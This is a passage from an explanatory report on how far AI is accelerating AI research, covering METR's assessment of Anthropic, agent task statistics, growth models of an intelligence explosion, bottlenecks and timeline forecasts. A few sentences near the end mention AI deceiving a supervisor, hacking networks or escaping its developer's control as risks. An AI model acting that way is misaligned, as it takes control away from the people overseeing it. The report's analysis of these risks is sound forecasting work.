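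That result is too old to show how AI affects programmers now, since the best models of early 2025 had time horizons of about an hour. It is still good evidence that people can misjudge even whether AI speeds up their own work or slows it down.

METR began a second experiment in August 2025, with more developers and newer tools, but by February 2026 it had decided that the data were unreliable (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026, *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*). More developers were refusing to take part because they did not want to work without AI. These were probably the people who gained most from it, so losing them would make the measured speed-up too small. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which changed who volunteered. Some participants ran several agents at once, and METR could not reliably measure how long they spent on each task.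 The second experiment therefore does not provide a reliable update to the 2025 result.

Anthropic's staff have since reported much larger gains. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), their average estimate in October 2026 was that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. They answered with emoji reactions on Slack, and METR treated the result as very loose evidence. The 12-fold figure is also an average, which a few very high answers can pull up, whereas the fourfold figure from March was a median. AI probably did help staff more in October than in March, but the two polls cannot show how much more.

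### Success on research tasks

Records of what AI agents accomplish avoid the problem of self-assessment if they count results. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern", its term for a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. At the time, its agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every human workday in its research organisation.

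*OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that this ratio counts running time, not discoveries or successful experiments. If a researcher gives the same bug to three agents for a day and keeps the best fix, three agent-workdays have produced one fix. The gain could also exceed the ratio, because an agent may do in an hour what takes a person several. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) cautions that overall progress would probably not keep up with such figures, since research has many potential bottlenecks.

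OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report (November 2026) estimates that in October agents completed, without help, 46 percent of the tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. The rate varied greatly with the type of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs but failed 75 percent of the time on complex code for inference, which means running finished models.

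These figures describe real work, and a doubling in seven months is a large change. But researchers choose which tasks to give the agents. If they assign harder tasks as the agents improve, the success rate understates the improvement. If they keep the hardest work for themselves, the rate overstates how much of the whole job agents could do.

The time saved also depends on how long it takes to check the results. Suppose researchers give agents 100 tasks that would each take the researchers three hours, or 300 hours in total. The agents complete 46, and the researchers do the other 54 themselves, which takes 162 hours. If checking each of the 100 results takes half an hour, the total is 212 hours and the work goes 1.4 times as fast. If checking takes an hour and a half, the total is 312 hours, which is longer than the work would have taken without the agents. Monitoring a training run is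 a good job to hand over partly because a false alarm is usually quick to dismiss.

Anthropic also tests its models on preset research tasks. It gives each new model code that trains a small AI model and asks for the fastest version that still passes the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. AI is therefore far better than people at improving something when a program can score every attempt. Anthropic warns against treating the 52-fold gain as a speed-up in real training, because the gain depends on how inefficient the starting code was.

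In another experiment, Anthropic's agents studied whether a weak AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The team measured how much each approach closed the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and that of the strong model when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23 percent of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97 percent, using 800 hours of combined working time and about $18,000 of computing. They designed every experiment themselves, though people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The result did not transfer cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic sells, which makes it weaker evidence about building better models.

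People at Anthropic still choose most of what to try next, but the company has also tested models on a small part of that work. It used 129 moments from real research sessions in which a researcher had taken a detour. Each model saw only the work up to that point and proposed a next step. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the model or the researcher had the better idea. Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, won 51 percent of the time. Mythos Preview won 64 percent in April 2026.

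Anthropic had picked moments where the researcher chose badly, so a score of 64 percent does not mean that Mythos Preview has better judgement than a researcher. When Anthropic repeated the test on 127 moments where the researcher's next move was already strong, the models won only about 20 percent of the time. At those two rates, a model would match the researcher overall only if about two-thirds of the researcher's decisions were bad.

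The rise from 51 to 64 percent is more informative, because every model was tested on the same moments. But nobody carried out the models' proposals, so the judge compared the known result of the researcher's choice with a guess about how the model's proposal would have turned out.

### The measured pace at Google DeepMind

A company can also score its successive models on a fixed index and see whether the scores rise faster than they used to. This is stronger evidence than any count of code or tasks, because the scores already reflect the effects of slow reviews and failed experiments. However, it does not show why the pace changed.

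Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. Its new model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, but the company credited this to more computing power and organisational investment. It reported no significant speed-up even though AI was writing most of its production code at the time. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes.

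Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, gave a different impression in an interview published on November 29. The News International, in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, reports that he called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains. He was using the term loosely, to mean AI that helps build its successors.

Both statements can be true. AI might have begun to help much more during the autumn. The index is better evidence than an interview about the pace up to October, but it cannot rule out that AI was already helping substantially, because progress might otherwise have slowed.

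### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most thorough outside check so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it from August 12 to October 29, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. They saw scores for unreleased models but neither requested nor received access to the models themselves. According to Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), METR does not accept payment for such work, although companies give it free use of their models.

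Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index. The estimates depend considerably on the method.

| Speed-up | Basis | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised METR | Overall judgement, including unpublished evidence | Bot Mutiny |
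| 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) | METR's main analysis of Anthropic's index | Bot Mutiny |
| 1.1 to 2.9 times | The same analysis with other assumptions | Bot Mutiny |
| 1.4 times | Models from all developers included | Bot Mutiny |

At 1.9 times the old rate, a year brings almost two years' worth of the earlier progress. The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 understates the uncertainty. Brinsa explains that it covers only the error in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include. It also leaves out the assumption about how the difficulty of the test questions is distributed. Changing that assumption stretches some parts of the scale and compresses others, which makes recent progress look faster or slower. Different versions of the assumption give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR found that most of them fit the data about equally well. Despite this range, Lorica (2026) considers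 the central finding significant in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*.

Results from unreleased models make it more likely that the acceleration is lasting. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the public models alone could fit a single jump when Mythos appeared, with the same rate of progress before and after. A single jump would bring later models forward by a fixed amount, whereas a faster rate would bring each generation forward by more than the last. Newer internal models continued on the steeper path, and including them raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

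The figure of 1.4 is evidence for the opposite, and METR offers two explanations for that figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its later progress look faster than it was, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. Anthropic's progress was also relatively slow before late 2025, while OpenAI's had sped up more than a year earlier, so Anthropic may partly have been catching up. A speed-up of 1.9 at one company is therefore compatible with a smaller one across the industry.

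### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. It thinks that factors other than AI played a large part in late 2025, but that AI accounted for most of the acceleration by October 2026, perhaps 80 percent. METR calls its judgement about October 2026 substantially uncertain.

Anthropic's staff had not reached a consensus. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

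The 80 percent is AI's share of the acceleration, and its share of all progress is smaller. If Anthropic's pace has doubled from 1 to 2, AI contributes 0.8 of the increase, which is 40 percent of current progress. Without AI, the pace would be 1.2. If the true speed-up is 1.4 times, AI's 80 percent share of the increase is a little under a quarter of current progress.

A doubling of overall progress can also be consistent with the twelvefold gain that staff reported for their own work. Cotra estimates that Anthropic's algorithms would have to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double overall progress without faster growth in computing power. She widens this range to between 2 and 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain. Squaring those numbers gives a gain in research labour of 4 to 9 times, and she raises the estimate to about 10 because the easiest improvements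 have already been made.

The closeness of 10 and 12 is only weak evidence for either figure, because squaring is correct only if labour and experimental computing contribute equally to algorithmic progress. If labour accounted for two-thirds of that progress, tripling its pace would take about 5 times the labour, and the poll's figure of 12 would look too high. If labour accounted for one-third, it would take 27 times the labour, and 12 would look too low.

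For now, AI mostly helps people do research. METR found that AI could not yet do very significant work on its own in the most important parts of model training, but Anthropic's researchers saw early signs that it might soon. How much AI speeds up research now is a separate question from whether that speed-up compounds.

### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the assessment. METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers." According to Bot Mutiny, the missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, key intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Outsiders can therefore examine the benchmark result but cannot check most of the reasoning behind the 80 percent.

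Mowshowitz thinks the redactions mean that METR saw a stronger case than it could publish. He may be right, since METR's overall judgement rests partly on the hidden material. But METR also said that much of this material had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it. The redacted evidence should therefore make readers less certain of the estimate, but it doesn't justify raising it.

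Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion about it. One member of METR's team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and acknowledged that the redactions made them harder to check.

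An earlier disclosure gives an idea of what outsiders can miss. Anthropic's public risk report in August 2026 described a significant speed-up from AI, but one of less than twofold. METR also read the private version, which Brinsa describes. In that version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but said the true factor could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

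METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low. METR also thought these models had plausibly crossed the company's own early warning threshold for automated research. It published the review on November 5, almost four months after the date of the models it reviewed.

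## Judging whether faster research will keep speeding itself up

By October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and AI probably accounted for most of the increase. This speedup could compound, because better models can do more of the research needed to build the next ones. But researchers find the easiest improvements first and each later one takes more work, so the speedup could also fade. How long takeoff lasts depends largely on which effect is stronger.

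### The feedback loop as an equation

Software efficiency is how much useful AI work a company gets from a fixed set of chips. It rises when researchers find better algorithms or training methods. Suppose AI does all of the research and the company buys no more chips. When efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. The next doubling is harder to achieve, so it comes sooner only if the extra researchers more than make up for the added difficulty.

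A standard equation from the economics of growth expresses this:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × L^λ

A is software efficiency, dA/dt is the speed at which it rises, and L is research effort. λ sets how much extra effort helps. At λ = 1, twice the effort produces twice the progress, while at lower values some researchers duplicate each other's work. β sets how quickly improvements get harder to find, and has nothing to do with the β in METR's curve. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate:

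growth rate of A = L^λ / A^β

If AI does all the research on fixed chips, L rises in proportion to A, so the growth rate is proportional to A^(λ−β). Growth therefore accelerates if the ratio λ/β is above 1 and fades if it is below 1. This ratio, r, is the returns to research. Over a long period of steady growth, r equals the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles.

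### An accelerating loop and a fading one

In this example, β is 1, so each doubling of efficiency halves the percentage growth that a given amount of research produces. The first doubling after full automation is assumed to take three months.

If λ is 1.2, doubling the research effort multiplies progress by 2^1.2, or about 2.3. The greater difficulty halves this to 1.15, so each doubling takes 0.87 times as long as the last. If λ is 0.7, doubling the effort multiplies progress by 1.62, which the greater difficulty cuts to 0.81. Each doubling then takes 1.23 times as long as the last.

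| | λ = 1.2 (r = 1.2) | λ = 0.7 (r = 0.7) |
|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 3.0 months | 3.0 months |
| Second doubling | 2.6 months | 3.7 months |
| Third doubling | 2.3 months | 4.5 months |
| Tenth doubling | 0.9 months | 19.5 months |
| Total for ten doublings | 17 months | 91 months |

The total of the shrinking series 3 + 2.6 + 2.3 and so on never exceeds about 23 months, however many terms are added. Taken literally, this means efficiency would become infinite before the end of the second year. That is impossible, because a fixed set of chips performs a finite number of operations per second and every useful task needs some of them. The equation also leaves out how long an experiment takes. The twentieth doubling would last less than a week, which is too short to train and test a large model. As efficiency approaches its ceiling, r must fall below 1 and growth must slow. The 23 months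 are therefore a rough estimate of how soon such limits would start to matter.

The two cases are hard to tell apart at first. Three doublings take about 8 months in one and 11 in the other, a gap that errors in measuring capabilities could easily hide.

An r below 1 rules out a runaway loop, but progress could still surge at first and give institutions a very fast year. Suppose efficiency was doubling every three months before automation, and full automation then multiplies research effort tenfold. With λ at 0.7, growth becomes five times as fast, and the first doubling takes 18 days. Later doublings take longer, but efficiency still rises about 200-fold in the ten months before growth falls back to its old rate, compared with about 11-fold if it had grown at the old rate throughout. Davidson (2026) argues in *Updates from METR report* that automating AI research would make progress much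 faster even if progress did not keep accelerating.

### Published estimates of r

Researchers estimate r by comparing past growth in efficiency with past growth in research effort. If efficiency doubled six times while cumulative effort doubled five times, r would be 1.2.

In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), written for the research organisation Forethought, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson reviewed the evidence and judged that r was more likely than not to be above 1. Davidson and Tom Houlden then modelled the consequences in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* (2025), using a range for r of 0.4 to 3.6 and a middle value of 1.2. They estimated about a 60 percent chance that the loop would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20 percent chance that it would compress more than ten.

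Because the range from 0.4 to 3.6 includes both worked cases, it leaves open whether growth would accelerate at all. The data come from years when people did the research and companies kept buying more chips, so applying them to AI researchers with a fixed supply of chips is a large extrapolation.

Even an exact value of r would not give a date, because r determines only whether each doubling is shorter than the last. How much shorter depends on the difference between λ and β. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5, r is still 1.2, but each doubling takes 0.93 times as long as the last, and the doublings take 45 months in total instead of 23.

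The ceiling on efficiency is even less certain. Davidson and Houlden's study estimated it from interviews about how far software could improve beyond the efficiency of the human brain. In a discussion of *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, its author called these estimates especially speculative and accepted that a wider range would be fair, which would give more weight to very dramatic outcomes.

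### Work that AI has not sped up

Both worked cases assume that AI does all the research. Until then, Amdahl's law limits the gain:

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the work that AI speeds up, and s is how many times faster that share becomes. If AI makes 80 percent of the work ten times faster, the work as a whole goes 1 / (0.2 + 0.08), or about 3.6, times as fast. If AI did that 80 percent instantly, the work as a whole would still go only five times as fast.

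Arvind Narayanan applied similar reasoning to software engineering in a conference keynote, which AI as Normal Technology published as *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026). He estimates that coding and debugging were about a third of the work. The rest is deciding what to build, then testing, maintaining and taking responsibility for the result. At that share, even instant coding would make the whole job only 1.5 times as fast. He adds that the other parts may be growing as coding shrinks.

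The law assumes that a project always needs the same mix of work, which can make the limit look tighter than it is. When code takes less effort to produce, researchers can switch to methods that use more code and less of their own time.

The limit also rises quickly near full automation. If AI did its share instantly, research would go 5 times as fast at 80 percent automation, 10 times at 90 percent and 100 times at 99 percent. A company could automate its research steadily for years with moderate gains, then speed up sharply as it automated the last few tasks. Amdahl's law therefore supports the two teams' shared expectation of moderate gains before strong AGI, but gives little reason to expect gains to stay moderate afterwards.

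### Computing power for experiments

If AI multiplies research labour while the number of chips stays the same, ideas start to arrive faster than they can be tested. More thought might reduce the number of experiments needed, but nobody knows by how much.

Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. If it is above 1, enough extra labour can make up for any shortage of chips, but if it is below 1, the supply of chips limits progress however much labour is added. Suppose labour and chips matter equally at the start and labour alone then grows tenfold. Effective research effort rises 4.3-fold if the elasticity is 2, 3.2-fold if it is 1, and only 1.8-fold if it is 0.5. With an elasticity of 0.5, even unlimited labour could at most double research effort.

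Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu estimated the elasticity in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Their baseline model gave about 2.6, which would let AI labour replace scarce chips. Their other model assumed that useful experiments must grow with the largest models, so a given number of chips can run fewer of them each year. It gave an elasticity close to zero, so extra labour would barely help.

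The choice between these models depends on whether a small test can show what will work in a very large AI model, and sometimes it cannot. Davidson raises the possibility that much algorithmic progress depends on methods that help only at a larger scale. If so, holding training compute fixed would slow the discovery of better algorithms, however many AI researchers were looking for them.

The doubled pace at Anthropic is useful new evidence here because it came without faster growth in training compute. Davidson thinks it counts against the most extreme view, that extra labour hardly helps. He finds a milder view more plausible, in which compute caps the speed-up at several times today's pace, and a twofold speed-up is too small to test that. According to Davidson, METR saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks over the next 12 months but was not confident.

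Even in the middle case, with an elasticity of 1 and equal shares, research effort rises only with the square root of labour when the number of chips is fixed. The feedback loop with λ = 1.2, which would otherwise accelerate, then behaves as if λ were 0.6, and growth fades.

### How much research can happen at once

Twice as much labour and machinery can always make twice as many cars, because a company can build a second copy of the factory, but two research teams that discover the same algorithm have still discovered only one. The economist Phil Trammell builds on this difference in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026). He objects that the standard growth equation allows progress to be arbitrarily fast if there is enough research labour. He gives the example of a robot factory, whose productivity no number of today's engineers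 could double in ten minutes, because they would have to find, make and test changes over several rounds.

He therefore adds a second input, parallelisation technology, which covers the tools for dividing up research, coordinating it and combining the results. Anthropic's software for running teams of AI agents is one example. Effective research effort becomes whichever is scarcer:

effective effort = the smaller of (raw effort, effort that can usefully run in parallel)

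AI research faces this limit in two ways. Each step of a training run depends on the steps before it, so more chips allow more runs at once but do not necessarily shorten any of them. Researchers also have to learn from one another's results and avoid duplicating work, which gets harder as their number grows.

An r above 1 is then no longer enough for a runaway loop. It still produces one if parallelisation technology improves at least as fast as raw research effort grows. If the technology improves more slowly than research effort grows, but faster than AI improves, growth still explodes, but later. If it improves just fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making growth accelerate indefinitely.

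In Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, AI researcher Nathan Lambert describes how this limit affects one person's work. A researcher gains a lot from three or four AI agents working on different parts of a problem. Some people can get more out of 30 or 40, but very few could think of 300 or 400 useful tasks a day. Lambert expects AI managers to run into the same problem soon, partly because similar models propose similar solutions. Trammell also sees this similarity as a limit of today's models, and suggests by analogy that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr.

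AI researchers also have advantages over a human team. Copies of an AI can start with the same knowledge, without years of training, and can share code and results. Trammell therefore thinks the switch from people to AI could bring a large one-time jump in how many researchers can work together. Developers could eventually make the copies more varied. Each copy can also become more intelligent, which speeds up research without adding more copies.

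Anthropic's pace suggests it has not yet hit a hard limit. Cotra estimates a tenfold gain in research labour, which she compares to each researcher living through ten days for every calendar day. She thinks Anthropic probably could not have achieved this by hiring any number of people. However, she inferred the figure from the overall pace, so it does not separately measure how well agents work in parallel.

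Few researchers have studied how quickly parallelisation technology improves. Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of agents the same problem, such as training the small language model NanoGPT more efficiently, and the same amount of time to work on it. Keeping the time fixed would help separate the effect of duplicated work from the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

### Losses at each round

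Lambert calls his overall prediction "lossy self-improvement". He expects AI to become central to building AI, but he thinks friction will keep progress closer to linear than exponential.

Much of the friction arises because AI can automate only narrow research. An agent can lower a model's test loss or raise a single score, but a leading general model has to do well on many measures at once. He estimates that more than 90 percent of the challenge in the later stages of training is gaining the last 1 to 3 percent of performance without making the model worse at something else. He remembers similar hype during his doctorate, between 2017 and 2022, about programs that searched automatically for better model designs, but they never changed his job. People also decide which projects get the chips, and he doubts that they will let AI use billions of dollars' worth for unsupervised experiments.

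In the equation, wasting a fixed share of research effort slows growth but doesn't stop it from accelerating. If half of all effort is wasted at every round and λ is 1.2, each doubling takes 2.3 times as long. The 23-month series then takes about 53 months, which gives institutions two and a half more years. To stop the acceleration, the losses have to increase as AI improves. Interconnects describes them as increasing, because more agents bring more repetition and more advanced systems are harder to improve.

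Conformity could also increasingly hold back research. In their original essay, which AI Futures Project quotes at length, Narayanan and Kapoor note that AI researchers have often crowded around popular ideas and neglected others, as they did with neural networks for decades. They cite an analysis of more than a billion citations, which found that new ideas have more trouble gaining attention in fields that publish more papers. A million copies of one model could make conformity worse. AI Futures Project agrees that conformity is a possible risk but does not think it rules out rapid self-improvement.

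In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel gives the best argument against Lambert's point about narrowness. He starts with mathematics, where AI solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven with a million-dollar reward, in 88 hours, though it could not ask deep new questions. Mathematicians value understanding more than solving many problems, but an AI company mainly wants to know which training recipe works. Persistent search and ideas borrowed from neighbouring fields might therefore be even more useful in AI research than in mathematics. Patel reports an AI researcher's view that people could have invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, two years earlier.

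One weakness of the comparison is that a new training recipe can cost more to check than a formal proof. A company may need an expensive full-scale run to learn whether the recipe works. Patel's argument shows that AI research may not need much human-style creativity, but computing power would still be scarce.

The doubled pace at Anthropic is consistent with Lambert's forecast. He expected 2026 to feel like a huge step, followed by slower gains once AI had made the easy improvements. Progress that follows this kind of S-shaped curve looks exponential at first.

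### Why faster research may not produce superintelligence

A company could automate its research and still be far from transforming the world. In his keynote for AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan regards recursive self-improvement, humanlike AI, economic transformation and superintelligence as separate achievements rather than a single event, and he thinks none of them implies any of the others.

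Self-improvement can mean very different things. At one extreme, a language model proposes many small changes to its design, tests them automatically and keeps those that work. Narayanan calls this glorified hyperparameter search (a search for the best settings). At the other extreme, AI replaces the creativity of hundreds of thousands of researchers. He thinks companies can achieve self-improvement in the laboratory, and that it might soon make AI much faster and more efficient, because a program can measure both.

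Humanlike AI would also need abilities that are hard to score. Narayanan's main example is creativity. He hypothesizes that people improve their mental representation of a problem as they work on it, which would explain why sleeping on it helps, and that present AI cannot do this. To test these hypotheses, his team gives agents a few thousand dollars and a research problem that people have worked on for months but whose solution is not yet online. Those people then judge the agents' work.

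In his talk, Narayanan also said that language models seemed nowhere close to making the surprising connections between fields that lead to great discoveries. That now looks much too pessimistic for mathematics, where Patel describes AI connecting ideas across fields to produce hundreds of important results. However, mathematical answers can be checked, so these results don't disprove Narayanan's claim about problems with no clear test of success.

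In his view, today's models are already good enough to transform the economy, but organisations will take decades to adapt to them. A self-improving model would not remove the need to connect AI to existing systems, supply it with professions' unwritten knowledge or change regulations.

Narayanan argues that many of the achievements people expect from superintelligence need more than thought. Curing cancer, for example, would require clinical trials, which can take thousands of patients and 10 to 15 years. Other goals may be impossible at any level of intelligence. Nobody can forecast the exact weather a year ahead, because tiny errors in the starting data grow until they make the forecast useless. Narayanan thinks a surprising number of tasks have limits like this, and that people are already close to them.

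For most other tasks, he argues, knowledge and tools limit people more than biology does. A visitor from the ancient world would find modern people superintelligent, though modern brains are no better than ancient ones. AI is one of those tools, so he expects progress in AI to make people more capable too. The relevant competition would be between AI acting alone and people using AI.

This is a strong argument that cures and economic growth will lag behind software, but it is weaker against loss of control, because hacking a network or deceiving a supervisor doesn't require slow steps like clinical trials. The argument also depends on people remaining useful partners. If an AI works much faster than people can follow, adding a person to the team may only slow it down. Narayanan treats keeping people in control as a political choice that will take hard work.

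### The reply about data efficiency

The AI Futures Project, which published AI 2027, replied to the point about self-driving cars by saying that AI could become able to learn from fewer examples. It sees no reason for this improvement to stop at the human level, especially as people differ enormously in how quickly they learn.

It applies the same reasoning to knowledge of society. Some people become very good at social science mostly by reading history and talking to others, with few formal experiments. ChatGPT was having a few hundred million conversations a day in 2025, and the team asks how efficient an AI would have to be to learn something useful from those conversations.

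The team also thinks superintelligence can be discussed even though the term is vague. "Larger than a human" is vague too, since a snake can be longer than a person but much thinner, yet a jumbo jet is clearly larger. The team expects some future AI to exceed human intelligence by a similarly obvious margin.

A more data-efficient AI might save years of drug development by choosing better molecules and so needing fewer trials, though a five-year trial would still take five years. AI research does not depend on such trials, so its main external limits are the number of chips and training time.

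### Cotra's extrapolation and what it assumes

On November 6, 2026, the day after METR published its assessment of Anthropic, Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, projected its findings forward. She wrote that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. She starts from her estimate that AI multiplies research labour at Anthropic about tenfold, and expects that multiple to grow as the models improve.

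Research progresses much further if its speedup compounds. Linch (2026), in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research*, gives the example of a pace that rises from twice the old rate to four times and then eight times. If each step lasted six months and the pace then doubled once more, two years would bring as much progress as 15 years at the old rate. At a constant twice the old rate, they would bring only four years' worth. Linch thinks superhuman AI could arrive as early as 2028 or 2029 even without compounding.

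The extrapolation assumes that METR's uncertain estimates of the speed-up and of AI's share in it are right, and that AI's help keeps growing fast enough. Cotra points out that faster progress uses up the easy improvements sooner. Suppose research labour had to double every year to keep progress steady. At twice the pace, it has to quadruple every year. If hiring only doubles the human staff each year, the factor by which AI multiplies their labour must also double every year to sustain that pace. If that factor stayed at ten, progress would surge and then gradually slow.

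Better models also have to keep adding a lot of research labour. Davidson changed his mind most about this link. During the period METR studied, Anthropic's models gained about two years' worth of progress on the capability index, far less than he would have expected such a large increase in labour to require. The link might not stay this strong, because under Amdahl's law gains are largest as a company automates its last few tasks, and that source of extra speed disappears once AI does everything.

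Finally, the extrapolation assumes that no new bottleneck appears, such as a severe shortage of chips for experiments. Davidson concludes that the evidence favours accelerating progress but is not overwhelming, and that it "could still go either way."

The AI Futures Project is more confident. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) converted METR's findings into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI, which put Anthropic five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. They forecast when a "superhuman AI researcher" will arrive, which is roughly when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human team working without AI.

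| Method | Forecast date |
|---|---|
| Extending recent gains in research taste, the skill of choosing good experiments | July or September 2027 |
| Extending staff's own estimates of how much AI speeds them up | Mid-2028 |
| Extending Anthropic's figures on how much research AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extending the growth in extra research speed per point on the capability index | July or December 2027 |
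| Running the team's full model and keeping only the results that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

The five dates agree fairly well, but they are not independent, because nearly all of them depend on data from Anthropic. The February date is the least secure, because less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the full model had given less than a 4 percent chance of such a large speed-up by November. Keeping only the matching results therefore means relying on a small and unusual set. When the team also required a speed-up of just 1.2 in May 2026, the forecast moved later.

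All of the team's forecasters now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

Other forecasters who take the loop seriously remain less certain. In a discussion reported in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Kokotajlo gave a more than 50 percent chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. The AI researcher Ege Erdil put the chance at around 20 percent. They agreed that even 20 percent was high enough for governments to need a plan.

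## Estimating how soon a new capability has effects outside the laboratory

The delay between a new AI capability and its effects outside the laboratory depends on who has to act first. AI can raise a country's productivity only after a great many firms change how they work, but misuse requires only that the person misusing the model has access to it. AI that escapes its developer's control can do damage before anyone outside the company has used it. So even if a superhuman AI researcher arrives in 2027, as Lifland and colleagues forecast, a government cannot tell from that date when schools, banks or hospitals will be affected.

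### From capability to adaptation

Software engineering has gone through the first three of Narayanan and Kapoor's four stages (capability, product, early adoption and adaptation) faster than most fields. Early adopters tried "vibe coding", or accepting the AI's code without much checking. They found it a poor way to make commercial software and developed more disciplined methods.

In the adaptation stage, people reorganise work around the technology. In his 2026 keynote for AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan speculates that if agents could write ten-million-line programs without serious bugs, firms could make their own software instead of buying a product designed for everyone, and there might be little need for software companies. He thinks adaptation takes decades and has barely begun, even among programmers.

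Part of the delay comes from knowledge that organisations never write down. If only three employees know how an insurer handles an unusual claim, no AI company can train a model on that knowledge. In their original essay, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that each sector, and sometimes each organisation, will therefore have to learn by using AI. Privacy rules and trade secrets will limit how much sectors and organisations can learn from one another.

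### Forty years of factory electrification

The electric factory is the main precedent cited for a delay between a new capability and its effects. A steam-powered factory had one huge engine, which drove all the machines through gears and belts. When electricity arrived, owners replaced the steam engine with electric power but left the rest of the factory as it was, and they gained little.

Electricity's main advantage was that it could supply power anywhere in a factory. Machines no longer had to stand where belts could reach them, so owners could arrange them in the order in which the product was made, as on an assembly line. That required new buildings and new ways of controlling production. Workers had more autonomy, so firms also had to change how they hired and trained people. Firms in each industry learned what worked by experimenting.

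The economic historian Paul David found that electricity had little visible effect on productivity statistics for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central generating station. American manufacturing began to switch from steam to electricity in the 1890s, electricity overtook steam around 1920, and the transition was complete only in the 1940s, according to testimony to the US Senate's banking committee (Rinehart, 2026).

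The precedent of factory electrification gives good reason to expect the largest gains from AI to come after firms reorganise. It is weaker evidence that this will take 40 years. Factory owners had to put up new buildings, which software does not require, and an owner whose old factory still ran well had reason to wait. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, a commentary on the normal-technology essay, suggests that AI might also adapt itself to the job, since an AI agent, unlike an electric motor, can read the company's manuals and ask a colleague how things are done. Narayanan replies that factory owners also hoped for a drop-in replacement, and it failed.

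### Slow adoption where mistakes are costly

Narayanan and Kapoor expect the longest delays where errors do serious harm. They and their colleagues had earlier compiled about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals by predicting what they will do, with examples including crime, insurance claims and child maltreatment. Most of these systems still relied on simple, decades-old statistical methods with a few hand-picked variables, and none used a transformer.

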